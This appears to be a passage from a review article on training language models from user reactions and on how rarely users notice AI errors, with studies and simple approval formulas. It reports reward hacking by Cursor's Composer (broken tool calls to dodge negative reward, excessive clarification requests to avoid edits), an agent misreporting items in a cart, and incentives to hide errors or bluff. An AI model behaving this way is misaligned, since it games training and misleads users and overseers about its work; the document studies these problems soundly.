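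Ten people compared answers in 50 conversations each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, and the model trained on predicted preferences 74.0% of the time. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers to requests without any user history, the benefit of the complaints almost disappeared. The model scored 35.2 when trained on rewrites that used the complaints and 34.7 when trained on rewrites made without them. The comparisons by people and by an LLM judge measured satisfaction, and only the reasoning tests in the experiment with simulated users measured correctness.

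### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the fact that a model can often identify what was wrong with an answer once it has read the user's reply. Their method needs neither the rating nor the rewrite. They split each conversation into triples $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the user's request, $y$ is the model's answer and $o$ is the user's next message. In the example, $o$ is "I said YES or NO only."

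The *hindsight policy* $\pi(\cdot \mid x, o)$ is the same model with the same weights, but with $o$ added to the prompt. The added text introduces it as a future user message and continues, "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The hindsight policy doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one token by token and calculates how probable each token would have been if the model had known what the user was going to say. The difference from the original probability is the token's *advantage*:

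$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

A positive advantage means that the user's message makes the token look better, and a negative one that it makes the token look worse. With invented probabilities, the beginning of the example might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.07 |
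| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |

The comma receives most of the penalty because the answer should have stopped there. After the comma, "water" is a natural continuation with or without the complaint. A thumbs down would have given all three tokens the same multiplier.

The training procedure repeats these steps:

1. The model receives the conversation $x$ and writes an answer $y$, and the system stores the probability of each token.
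2. The user sends the next message $o$. If the conversation ends instead, there is no update.
3. The system adds $o$ to the prompt and recalculates the probability of every token in the answer.
4. It computes the advantages and changes the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.
5. The updated model answers the next request.

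This is a form of *self-distillation*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here both are the same model, and the teacher has simply read one more message. At each position, the training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})}\big[A_i\big]$$

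The equation follows from the definition of the divergence. It means that bringing the student closer to the teacher is the same as raising the average advantage. The system treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update, so training moves the student towards the teacher.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also work out what this procedure would optimise under idealised assumptions. Suppose the model treats the user's message as evidence in the way Bayes' rule prescribes:

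$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\; p(o \mid x, y)$$

Here $p(o \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the user writes $o$ after receiving $y$. Suppose also that users tend to write messages that have higher reward for them. The average advantage of a whole answer then equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. The update therefore maximises the value that this user places on the answer, which can differ from the answer's accuracy.

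The same assumption about Bayes' rule shows what happens to the shop owner's program. Let $y_c$ be a version that converts the order times correctly and $y_w$ one that does not. The owner cannot tell them apart and is equally likely to write "perfect, thanks" after either, so $p(o \mid x, y)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, o)}{\pi(y_w \mid x, o)} = \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}$$

The user's thanks do not change the odds between the correct program and the wrong one. Real models only roughly follow Bayes' rule, but they still cannot get information about time zones from a message that contains none. The same calculation applies to a complaint whether it is justified or mistaken.

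### Results by model

The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback, such as dissatisfaction or requests for revision. About 6,000 of them had no follow-up after the first answer, and the remaining 14,000 yielded around 50,000 triples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models in the experiment learned from reactions to other models' answers. The researchers treat this departure from the procedure above as an approximation.

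They trained four small open models and tested each before and after:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
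| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The largest gain, from 37.9 to 46.1, is on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge chooses between two answers. An LLM judge also scores Arena-Hard, including its mathematics and coding tasks. IFEval checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, such as a length limit, and the complaint "YES or NO only" is about this kind of instruction. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions with known answers and is the only test in the table that directly measures factual correctness. Scores on it changed by less than one point. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training on complaints and 36.5% after.

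Qwen3-4B improved the most on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model can interpret follow-up messages reliably, which smaller models do less well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly observes that feedback helps only if it is informative and the model can interpret it. But the evidence here is one model's result on one test, and Olmo3-7B-SFT, which Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider less suited to the method, showed no such fall.

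When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the gains cannot have come from copying ChatGPT. Selecting conversations with visible feedback clearly helped, because when they trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen WildChat conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose by only 1.4 points and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

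The method also adapted quickly to individual tastes. With a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the trained Qwen3-4B beat the original in over 95% of comparisons after 200 interactions. The judge in these comparisons was told to ignore factual correctness, so the result measures only satisfaction.

### What the model learns from silence

The model learned nothing from the 6,000 conversations without a follow-up, which were 30% of the selection. The last answer in each of the other conversations has no follow-up either, so it forms no triple. That answer may be the one the user accepted, as when the shop owner closes the window. A factual error in it receives no negative advantage, and the model remains about as likely to repeat it as before, unless training on other conversations changes that.

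Users who change the subject still leave a next message. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked at twelve or so such cases and found advantages close to zero, as one would hope. The advantages were occasionally slightly positive, especially on tokens the model had been uncertain about. The researchers suggest that the hindsight policy treats a change of subject as neutral or mildly favourable evidence about the previous answer. If so, users who move on without noticing an error may make the model a little more likely to repeat it.

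Developers must decide how to count a user's silence, and they have chosen differently. In Meta's heart data, silence counted as 0, the same as a bad answer. When a developer trains a model to imitate edited answers, silence counts as full approval. In Kongsilp's system, the program that read users' reactions abstained when a user said nothing or reacted unclearly. This kept most bad examples out of the nightly training, but it also left few good ones. In the latest version, four out of five models performed close to the level of a model trained on true outcomes for the first two weeks. By day 60, their performance had fallen to that of models that had judged their own work.

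### Sorting the contents of a message

A single message often mixes corrections with preferences and new requests, but the self-distillation described so far treats it as one piece. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* has the base model split the message into parts first. In one of its examples, a message contains a factual correction, a length limit, a request for a kitchen analogy and an unrelated request for a poem. Each part is sorted by whether an answer could leave it out and still fully satisfy the original request. No valid answer can ignore the correction or the limit, so these change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation. The analogy is optional, and a separate set of weights learns when such refinements are appropriate. The request for a poem has no effect on training.

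"YES or NO only" would change the default because it repeats a requirement from the original request, but "The column is total" would not, because the shop owner's request had left the column name open. This approach keeps one user's facts from spreading to everybody. It cannot recover a correction that the message does not contain, and it relies on the base model to decide what the task required.

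*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings with self-distillation in a system that trains while people are using it. A separate model judges several times from each reaction whether the previous step was good, bad or neutral, and the majority verdict becomes a reward. If the reaction also explains what should have been different, that model condenses it into a short hint, which replaces the raw message in the hindsight prompt. In simulations with users from different professions, the system adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions. The paper mentions "thanks, looks good" as a reaction with a clear verdict and no hint. The shop owner's thanks would therefore count as a reward for every token of the program, including those that misplace the evening orders.

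A model can also write such hints about its own failures. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) recommends this for errors the model can recognise afterwards, such as malformed or repeated calls to a program. About a third of the hints were wrong or empty, and the paper does not claim that the method works for failures the model cannot diagnose even in retrospect.

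### Cursor's production loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on live user reactions. The public information about this comes from the company. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version on fixed tasks and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. Because the cycle is short, nearly all of the feedback concerns the version being trained, unlike the feedback in the old ChatGPT logs.

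In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also responded 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't separate the effect of better code from the effect of shorter waits, which could reduce complaints on their own.

An edit that stays is better evidence than a heart, because people run their code, and many faults make it crash. But it still measures acceptance. The shop owner's program would count as a success on both user measures, since the owner kept it and did not complain. The fixed tests come closer to measuring correctness. They include CursorBench, which *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a collection of tasks from the company's own engineers, scored on code quality and efficiency as well as on whether the code works. According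 to the same report, the main reinforcement learning for the next model, Composer 2, takes place in simulated coding sessions, where the reward depends partly on correctness.

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format. The training system originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success scores +1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6, while a discarded example contributes 0. Composer began to issue broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company describes these calls as deliberate, but the incentive is enough to explain them. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

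In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user for clarification when an edit was risky, because part of the reward depended on its edits and code it never wrote could not lower its score. Asking is often the right thing to do, so the change was harder to recognise as a fault. But nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

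### Whether real users make reward hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that the hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher reward means a better model by definition.

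That condition already contains most of the argument's conclusion. Users object to failures they can see. A program that silently skips the rows it cannot read will draw fewer complaints than one that crashes, and it may well stay in the user's code longer, so it would score better on Cursor's measures. The argument therefore holds for failures that are visible to users or to the company's own monitoring. The clarifying questions belong to the second group, since Cursor says it noticed them because the editing rate fell, not because users complained. Monitoring also works without live users. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and added rewards to correct such habits.

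Meta's experiment is evidence against a general version of the claim. The variant that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts from real users, so the hearts did not reveal the problem, and the researchers found it by reading the conversations. The cases are not quite alike, because Meta trained on a fixed model of past hearts, and a live loop might have picked up users' irritation later.

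*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues, much as Cursor does, that real user signals reduce reward hacking in a video recommendation system because they reflect what users actually prefer. In its live test, training on those signals increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. Watch time is itself a user signal, so this comparison cannot show whether people were better served or only spent more time watching.

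Timing limits the argument too. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas the shop owner's accountant finds the discrepancy in March. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as models take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result rather than a single edit. That should help with faults that only show up when the whole program runs. But users can still miss other faults in a complete result, as the shop owner did when calling the full list of monthly averages perfect.

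## Which errors users fail to notice

The time-zone error in the shop owner's program is an *unnoticed error*, meaning that the user did not recognise it as an error. The *detection rate*, the probability that a user notices a given error, depends heavily on the error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had programmers work with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault. The programmers fixed the fault 75% of the time in one task and 8% in another.

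### Unnoticed and unreported errors

Some users notice an error and say nothing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. One participant noticed a mistake in a list of recipes the agent had compiled but decided it was acceptable.

If users notice an error with probability $d$, and those who notice it report it with probability $r$, the developer hears about a fraction $d \times r$ of its occurrences. Suppose 80% of users notice that an answer is too long and 2.5% of those complain, while 4% notice a wrong date and half of those complain. Both errors produce two complaints per hundred occurrences. A more convenient feedback button could in principle raise complaints about length to 80 per hundred, but complaints about dates to no more than 4. To learn about the wrong dates that users miss,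 the developer needs information that users don't have, such as a test with a known answer or a review by an expert.

Logs seldom show whether a user missed an error or noticed it and did not react. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used a language model to sort failures in real chats into visible and invisible ones. It counts a failure as invisible if the user did not catch the problem or did not react to it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 visit notes and filled in an error survey for 356 of them (4.7%). The physicians may have read and corrected many of the other notes, but the survey does not record this.

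Asking all users to judge an answer can bring out doubts they would otherwise not mention. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians whose diagnoses stayed the same or got worse after a biased answer from a language model still tended to rate such answers poorly. The estimates are very imprecise, but they suggest that ratings can help identify a bad answer even when physicians' diagnoses don't.

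### Why errors go unnoticed

People often ask an assistant about subjects they don't know well, so the answers are hard for them to judge. Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (2026) analyses interviews with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Among the 62 who named an obstacle to checking, the most common was a lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected it to be time pressure. Some non-technical participants had let Claude guide them through building software and could not tell good design decisions from bad ones. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to assess Claude's recommendations.

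Users could find some other errors, but checking for them takes more time than it is worth. If a user sees a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost $100, and expects a ten-minute check to find it half the time, checking saves $1 on average, which is too little to justify the time. Skipping the check is reasonable for each user, but if a million users skip it, the developer hears nothing about 20,000 mistakes. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify.

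Good writing can also hide an error. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Of ChatGPT's answers, 52% contained incorrect information. Participants in a user study overlooked it 39% of the time, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons because it was thorough and well phrased. These percentages describe a chatbot from 2023, but later models write at least as fluently.

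Users sometimes miss an error because the output they are reading doesn't show it. If an AI-written clinical note leaves out an allergy, the rest of the note still reads well. *For the record*, a review of such tools, points out that to find an omission, the reader must recognise what is absent. An agent can also misreport what it did. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant asked an agent to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must either rely on the agent's report or inspect the record of its actions themselves.

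A mistake may also have no visible effect until later. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes assistants that recommend software packages that do not exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name, and a developer who follows the recommendation then installs it without seeing an error. With agents, users may notice a mistake too late to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes systems that return control to the user only after a consequential action has begun or finished.

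Finally, the user may share the mistake. If the shop owner had written that the order times were in California time, the program would have matched the request, and the owner would have had no reason to object. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases with simulated patients. All six diagnosed much less accurately when the patients' cognitive biases influenced the consultation. A real patient who already believes a diagnosis seems unlikely to correct a model for agreeing with it.

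These causes call for different remedies. More time helps a programmer who skipped a check, but it does little for an owner who can't read code. The original time-zone error went unnoticed for several reasons. The owner couldn't read the code, the averages looked plausible, and the discrepancy with the bank only appeared in March.

### Programmers and AI-written code

Concern about unnoticed faults in AI-written code predates ChatGPT. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave some participants an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. They wrote significantly less secure code than participants without the assistant, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. An experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, reviewed in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, found a smaller effect, with programmers who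 wrote C code with an assistant producing about 10% more security bugs than the control group.

More recent experiments measure detection directly. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, lines of code that check whether a program's result meets a condition. In a session of 45 to 60 minutes, each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly.

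One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The faulty assertion compared this result with a list that could still contain duplicates, so it would reject a correct answer if, for example, the number 1 appeared twice in the first list. The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion uses both lists and the right kind of comparison.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the faulty ones as faulty, about the rate expected from guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In a follow-up study, ten developers talked through their reasoning, and many compared the parts of the assertion with the function's written description. This makes a missing condition easier to notice than a flaw in the logic.

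The study by Dissanayake and colleagues was closer to ordinary work, because its 36 participants could run and edit the code and question the agent. Each participant completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a set of automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants had no fixed time limit and moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

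In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The researchers traced what happened in the 71 hidden-fault tasks with a recorded outcome:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
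| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. They missed most of the others because their checks were too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own solution. In five tasks, participants misread a result on their screen that revealed the fault. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults that remained, so asking users how sure they are would not have identified the bad code.

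### Agents and long reports

An agent that works through many steps gives its user much more to inspect. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used a browser agent that displayed its plan, actions and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the participants and the agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong. They failed on five of ten recipe lists and, when asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, gave a wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. The participants found the record of the agent's actions long and repetitive.

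In the final study, another 12 employees judged finished answers from an agent running on GPT-5, with a soft limit of five minutes each. Half of the answers were wrong. With the original interface, participants judged 73% of all answers correctly. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones. Some who accepted a wrong answer justified their decision by saying the agent's plan was reasonable, but the agent had made the mistake while carrying out the plan.

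Reports produced by research agents are even harder to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark that tested whether the pages cited in AI-written reports supported the claims. The share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. At 78%, about 11 citations in a report with 50 would not support their claims, and a reader would have to open all 50 pages to find them.

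The cause of an error may lie in a step the reader never sees. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through research systems in which several agents pass material to one another. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of those were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. The paper did not measure how many of these errors readers notice.

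### Automation bias in medicine

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 account by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes both this bias and complacency to limited attention. People are most likely to skip an independent check when they have a lot else to think about.

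Medicine provides some of the clearest experiments, because researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A trusted suggestion can therefore strongly influence a specialist, but the researchers invented the product and made 30% of its later suggestions wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

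Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a working system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer. Seeing the system's answers raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the physician had first answered correctly and the system was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer.

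That is 35% of the cases in which the system could have misled a physician who was right, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. The choice of denominator also matters for *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which reports automation bias of about 7% among pathologists estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was right. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

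### How often people check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, three-quarters said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never, some because they used AI only for entertainment. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

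These are people's descriptions of their own habits, and they don't show whether the checks worked. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study made extra checks in 92% of the hidden-fault tasks and still left most of the faults in place. In the survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when errors are hard to detect, because nothing prompts the user to look.

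Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used Claude to classify 9,830 conversations from one week. In about 12% of them, Claude made something, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than users in the others to state their goal clearly, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1).

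Anthropic suggests that a polished product may discourage questions. It also offers two less worrying explanations: facts may matter less in these tasks, for example when somebody is designing a web page, or users may test the product outside the chat. The interviews support the last possibility, since 51% of participants described comparing Claude's work with something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data or another person. In ten accounts, participants mentioned asking a second AI. Most of those who answered the survey questions used AI every day, so their checking habits are probably better than average. Still, a developer who counts only the challenges in the log will underestimate how much users check.

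### What helps people notice errors, and what misleads them

Knowledge of the subject most consistently helps users notice errors, but knowledgeable users still miss some. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the six beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Review can work very well when the reviewer knows the facts, as a clinician does after seeing a patient. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

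More time helps users notice errors if they spend it examining the right thing. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks whose hidden fault they fixed and 5.8 minutes on the others. Finding the fault may explain part of the difference, since participants then had to repair and retest the code. They also spent a smaller share of their time typing in the successful tasks, probably because they stopped to read and think.

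Tests can expose errors that rereading would miss, but only if they cover them. One participant in the same study said of the automatic checks and test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, wrote a test for it and found the fault. The shop owner could expose the error by testing an order placed at 8 p.m. on 31 January, which the program would count in February. However, the owner would have to suspect the time zones already to think of this test.

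Seeing one failure can make people more careful. Between the two rounds of the experiment, participants learned how their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. This effect may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this result as suggestive.

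Sources are useful evidence, but they may also make wrong answers more persuasive. In Chanda and colleagues' study, three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The system was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% otherwise. Physicians who had answered incorrectly were much more likely to adopt a correct answer if they thought a source supported it (77% against 34%). But when the system was wrong, physicians who saw support for its answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw none. The citations may not have caused these changes, because the physicians judged the support themselves and may have read a source more generously when they already found the answer convincing.

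Explanations have a poor record of helping users notice errors. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments describing the assertions did not improve the programmers' judgements overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments reduced the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones, and raised average confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

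Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to solve the problem with a better interface. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each to the relevant screenshot, and marked every requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. According to the paper's averages, the whole gain came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers, since they again caught 13 of the 24 wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, up from 3.64.

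The marks in this interface indicated uncertainty, but they relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface displayed a green tick. General warnings avoid this problem but give users little to act on. People in Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to verify the results, though some wanted to know how to verify them. The survey did not test whether either kind of message helps people find errors.

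### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Laboratory studies may overestimate how often people notice errors in everyday use. Participants know that somebody is studying their judgement, and they see many errors. Half of the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study were wrong, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. After learning about a failure in the first round, one programmer suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. In ordinary use, people learn to stop checking after long runs of good answers. Several people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they had checked the results at first and then come to trust them.

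The detection rates could also be too low. Another programmer made less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and would presumably have been more careful with code for a paying customer. Participants also judge answers to questions they did not ask, whereas the shop owner knows roughly what a normal month looks like. Finally, researchers choose or plant the errors, and the rates differed so much between the easiest and hardest tasks that a different selection would have given a different average.

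The results also depend on the models used. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the physicians' answers from Llama 4 Scout. A newer model may make fewer of the mistakes people catch easily, so users could notice a smaller share of its errors even as its answers improve. A session of about an hour also cannot show how many errors people discover months later, after the consequences appear.

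Interviews cover longer periods but miss a different group of errors, the ones people never discover. Anthropic collected 18 accounts of mistakes by Claude that people had initially overlooked, and the interviewees could describe them only because they later found out about them.

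## What training does with errors nobody reports

The shop owner complained about the crash and praised the program that counted some evening orders in the wrong month. A simple formula shows the result of training on many reactions like these.

Suppose an answer is right with probability $c$, and users notice an error with probability $d$, the detection rate. Suppose also that they approve of every right answer and of every wrong answer whose error they miss. They then disapprove only when the answer is wrong and they notice, which happens with probability $(1-c)d$. The approval rate is therefore

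$$A = 1-(1-c)\,d$$

Approval rises when accuracy $c$ goes up, because users have fewer errors to notice, and when the detection rate $d$ goes down, because they notice fewer of the errors the model makes. Raising $c$ by one percentage point adds $d$ points of approval, and lowering $d$ by one point adds $1-c$ points. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and its users notice 5% of its errors, another point of accuracy raises approval by 0.05 points, and a one-point drop in detection raises it by 0.1. Whenever $d$ is smaller than $1-c$, making errors harder to notice raises approval more per point than making them rarer.

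The formula doesn't show which change is easier to make. A better search tool might raise $c$ by ten points while hardly changing $d$. The formula also leaves out complaints about correct answers and users who notice an error but don't report it.

### A thousand answers

The average detection rate can fall even if no individual error becomes harder to see. In an invented example, 200 answers are wrong. Half contain a conspicuous error, such as a crash, which 80% of users notice, and half contain a subtle error, such as the wrong time zone, which 5% notice. Suppose each round of training removes errors in proportion to their detection rate, so 80% of the conspicuous errors disappear and 5% of the subtle ones. After one round, 20 conspicuous errors and 95 subtle ones remain, and the average detection rate has fallen from 42.5% to about 18%.

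| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| All errors | 200 | 115 | 94 |
| Complaints | 85 | 21 | 8 |
| Subtle errors as a share of all errors | 50% | 83% | 96% |
| Average detection rate | 42.5% | 18% | 8% |

After one round, complaints have fallen by 76% but errors by only 42.5%. Users get 85 fewer wrong answers per thousand, but a developer who measures errors by complaints will think the model has improved almost twice as much as it has. Users may also overestimate the improvement and check answers less often, which would lower the detection rate further.

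The proportional rule is an assumption, but the formula for the optimal RLHF policy gives a similar result. Here the reward is the probability of approval, which is 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for a conspicuous error and 0.95 for a subtle one. If the base policy makes each kind of error in 10% of answers, then with $\beta = 3$ conspicuous errors fall to 1.0% of answers and subtle ones to 9.6%.

A larger $\beta$ would remove more of both errors. Training multiplies the odds of a wrong answer against the right one by $e^{-\beta d}$, so cutting those odds to a tenth takes $\beta = 2.9$ for the conspicuous error and 46 for the subtle one. In this ideal case, strong enough training removes any error that users sometimes notice. But a $\beta$ of 46 almost removes the penalty that keeps the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. And if users never notice an error, its odds against the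 right answer stay the same at any $\beta$.

### Guessing or admitting ignorance

Suppose a user asks when a local tax rule took effect, and the model has a 20% chance of guessing the date correctly. It can guess or answer "I don't know", which users approve of half the time. If users notice 10% of wrong dates and approve of all other guesses, the approval rate for guessing is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.92$, far above the 0.5 for "I don't know". If they notice 80%, the rate for guessing falls to 0.36, and "I don't know" gets more approval.

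With $a$ as the approval rate for admissions, bluffing pays when

$$1-(1-c)\,d > a, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d < \frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

In this example, the model gains by bluffing if users notice fewer than 62.5% of its wrong dates. Even a model whose guesses are always wrong gains if users notice fewer than half of them. Users who appreciate honesty weaken this incentive. If they approved of 90% of admissions, the 62.5% threshold would fall to 12.5%, but the model would still gain by bluffing if they noticed only 10% of the wrong dates.

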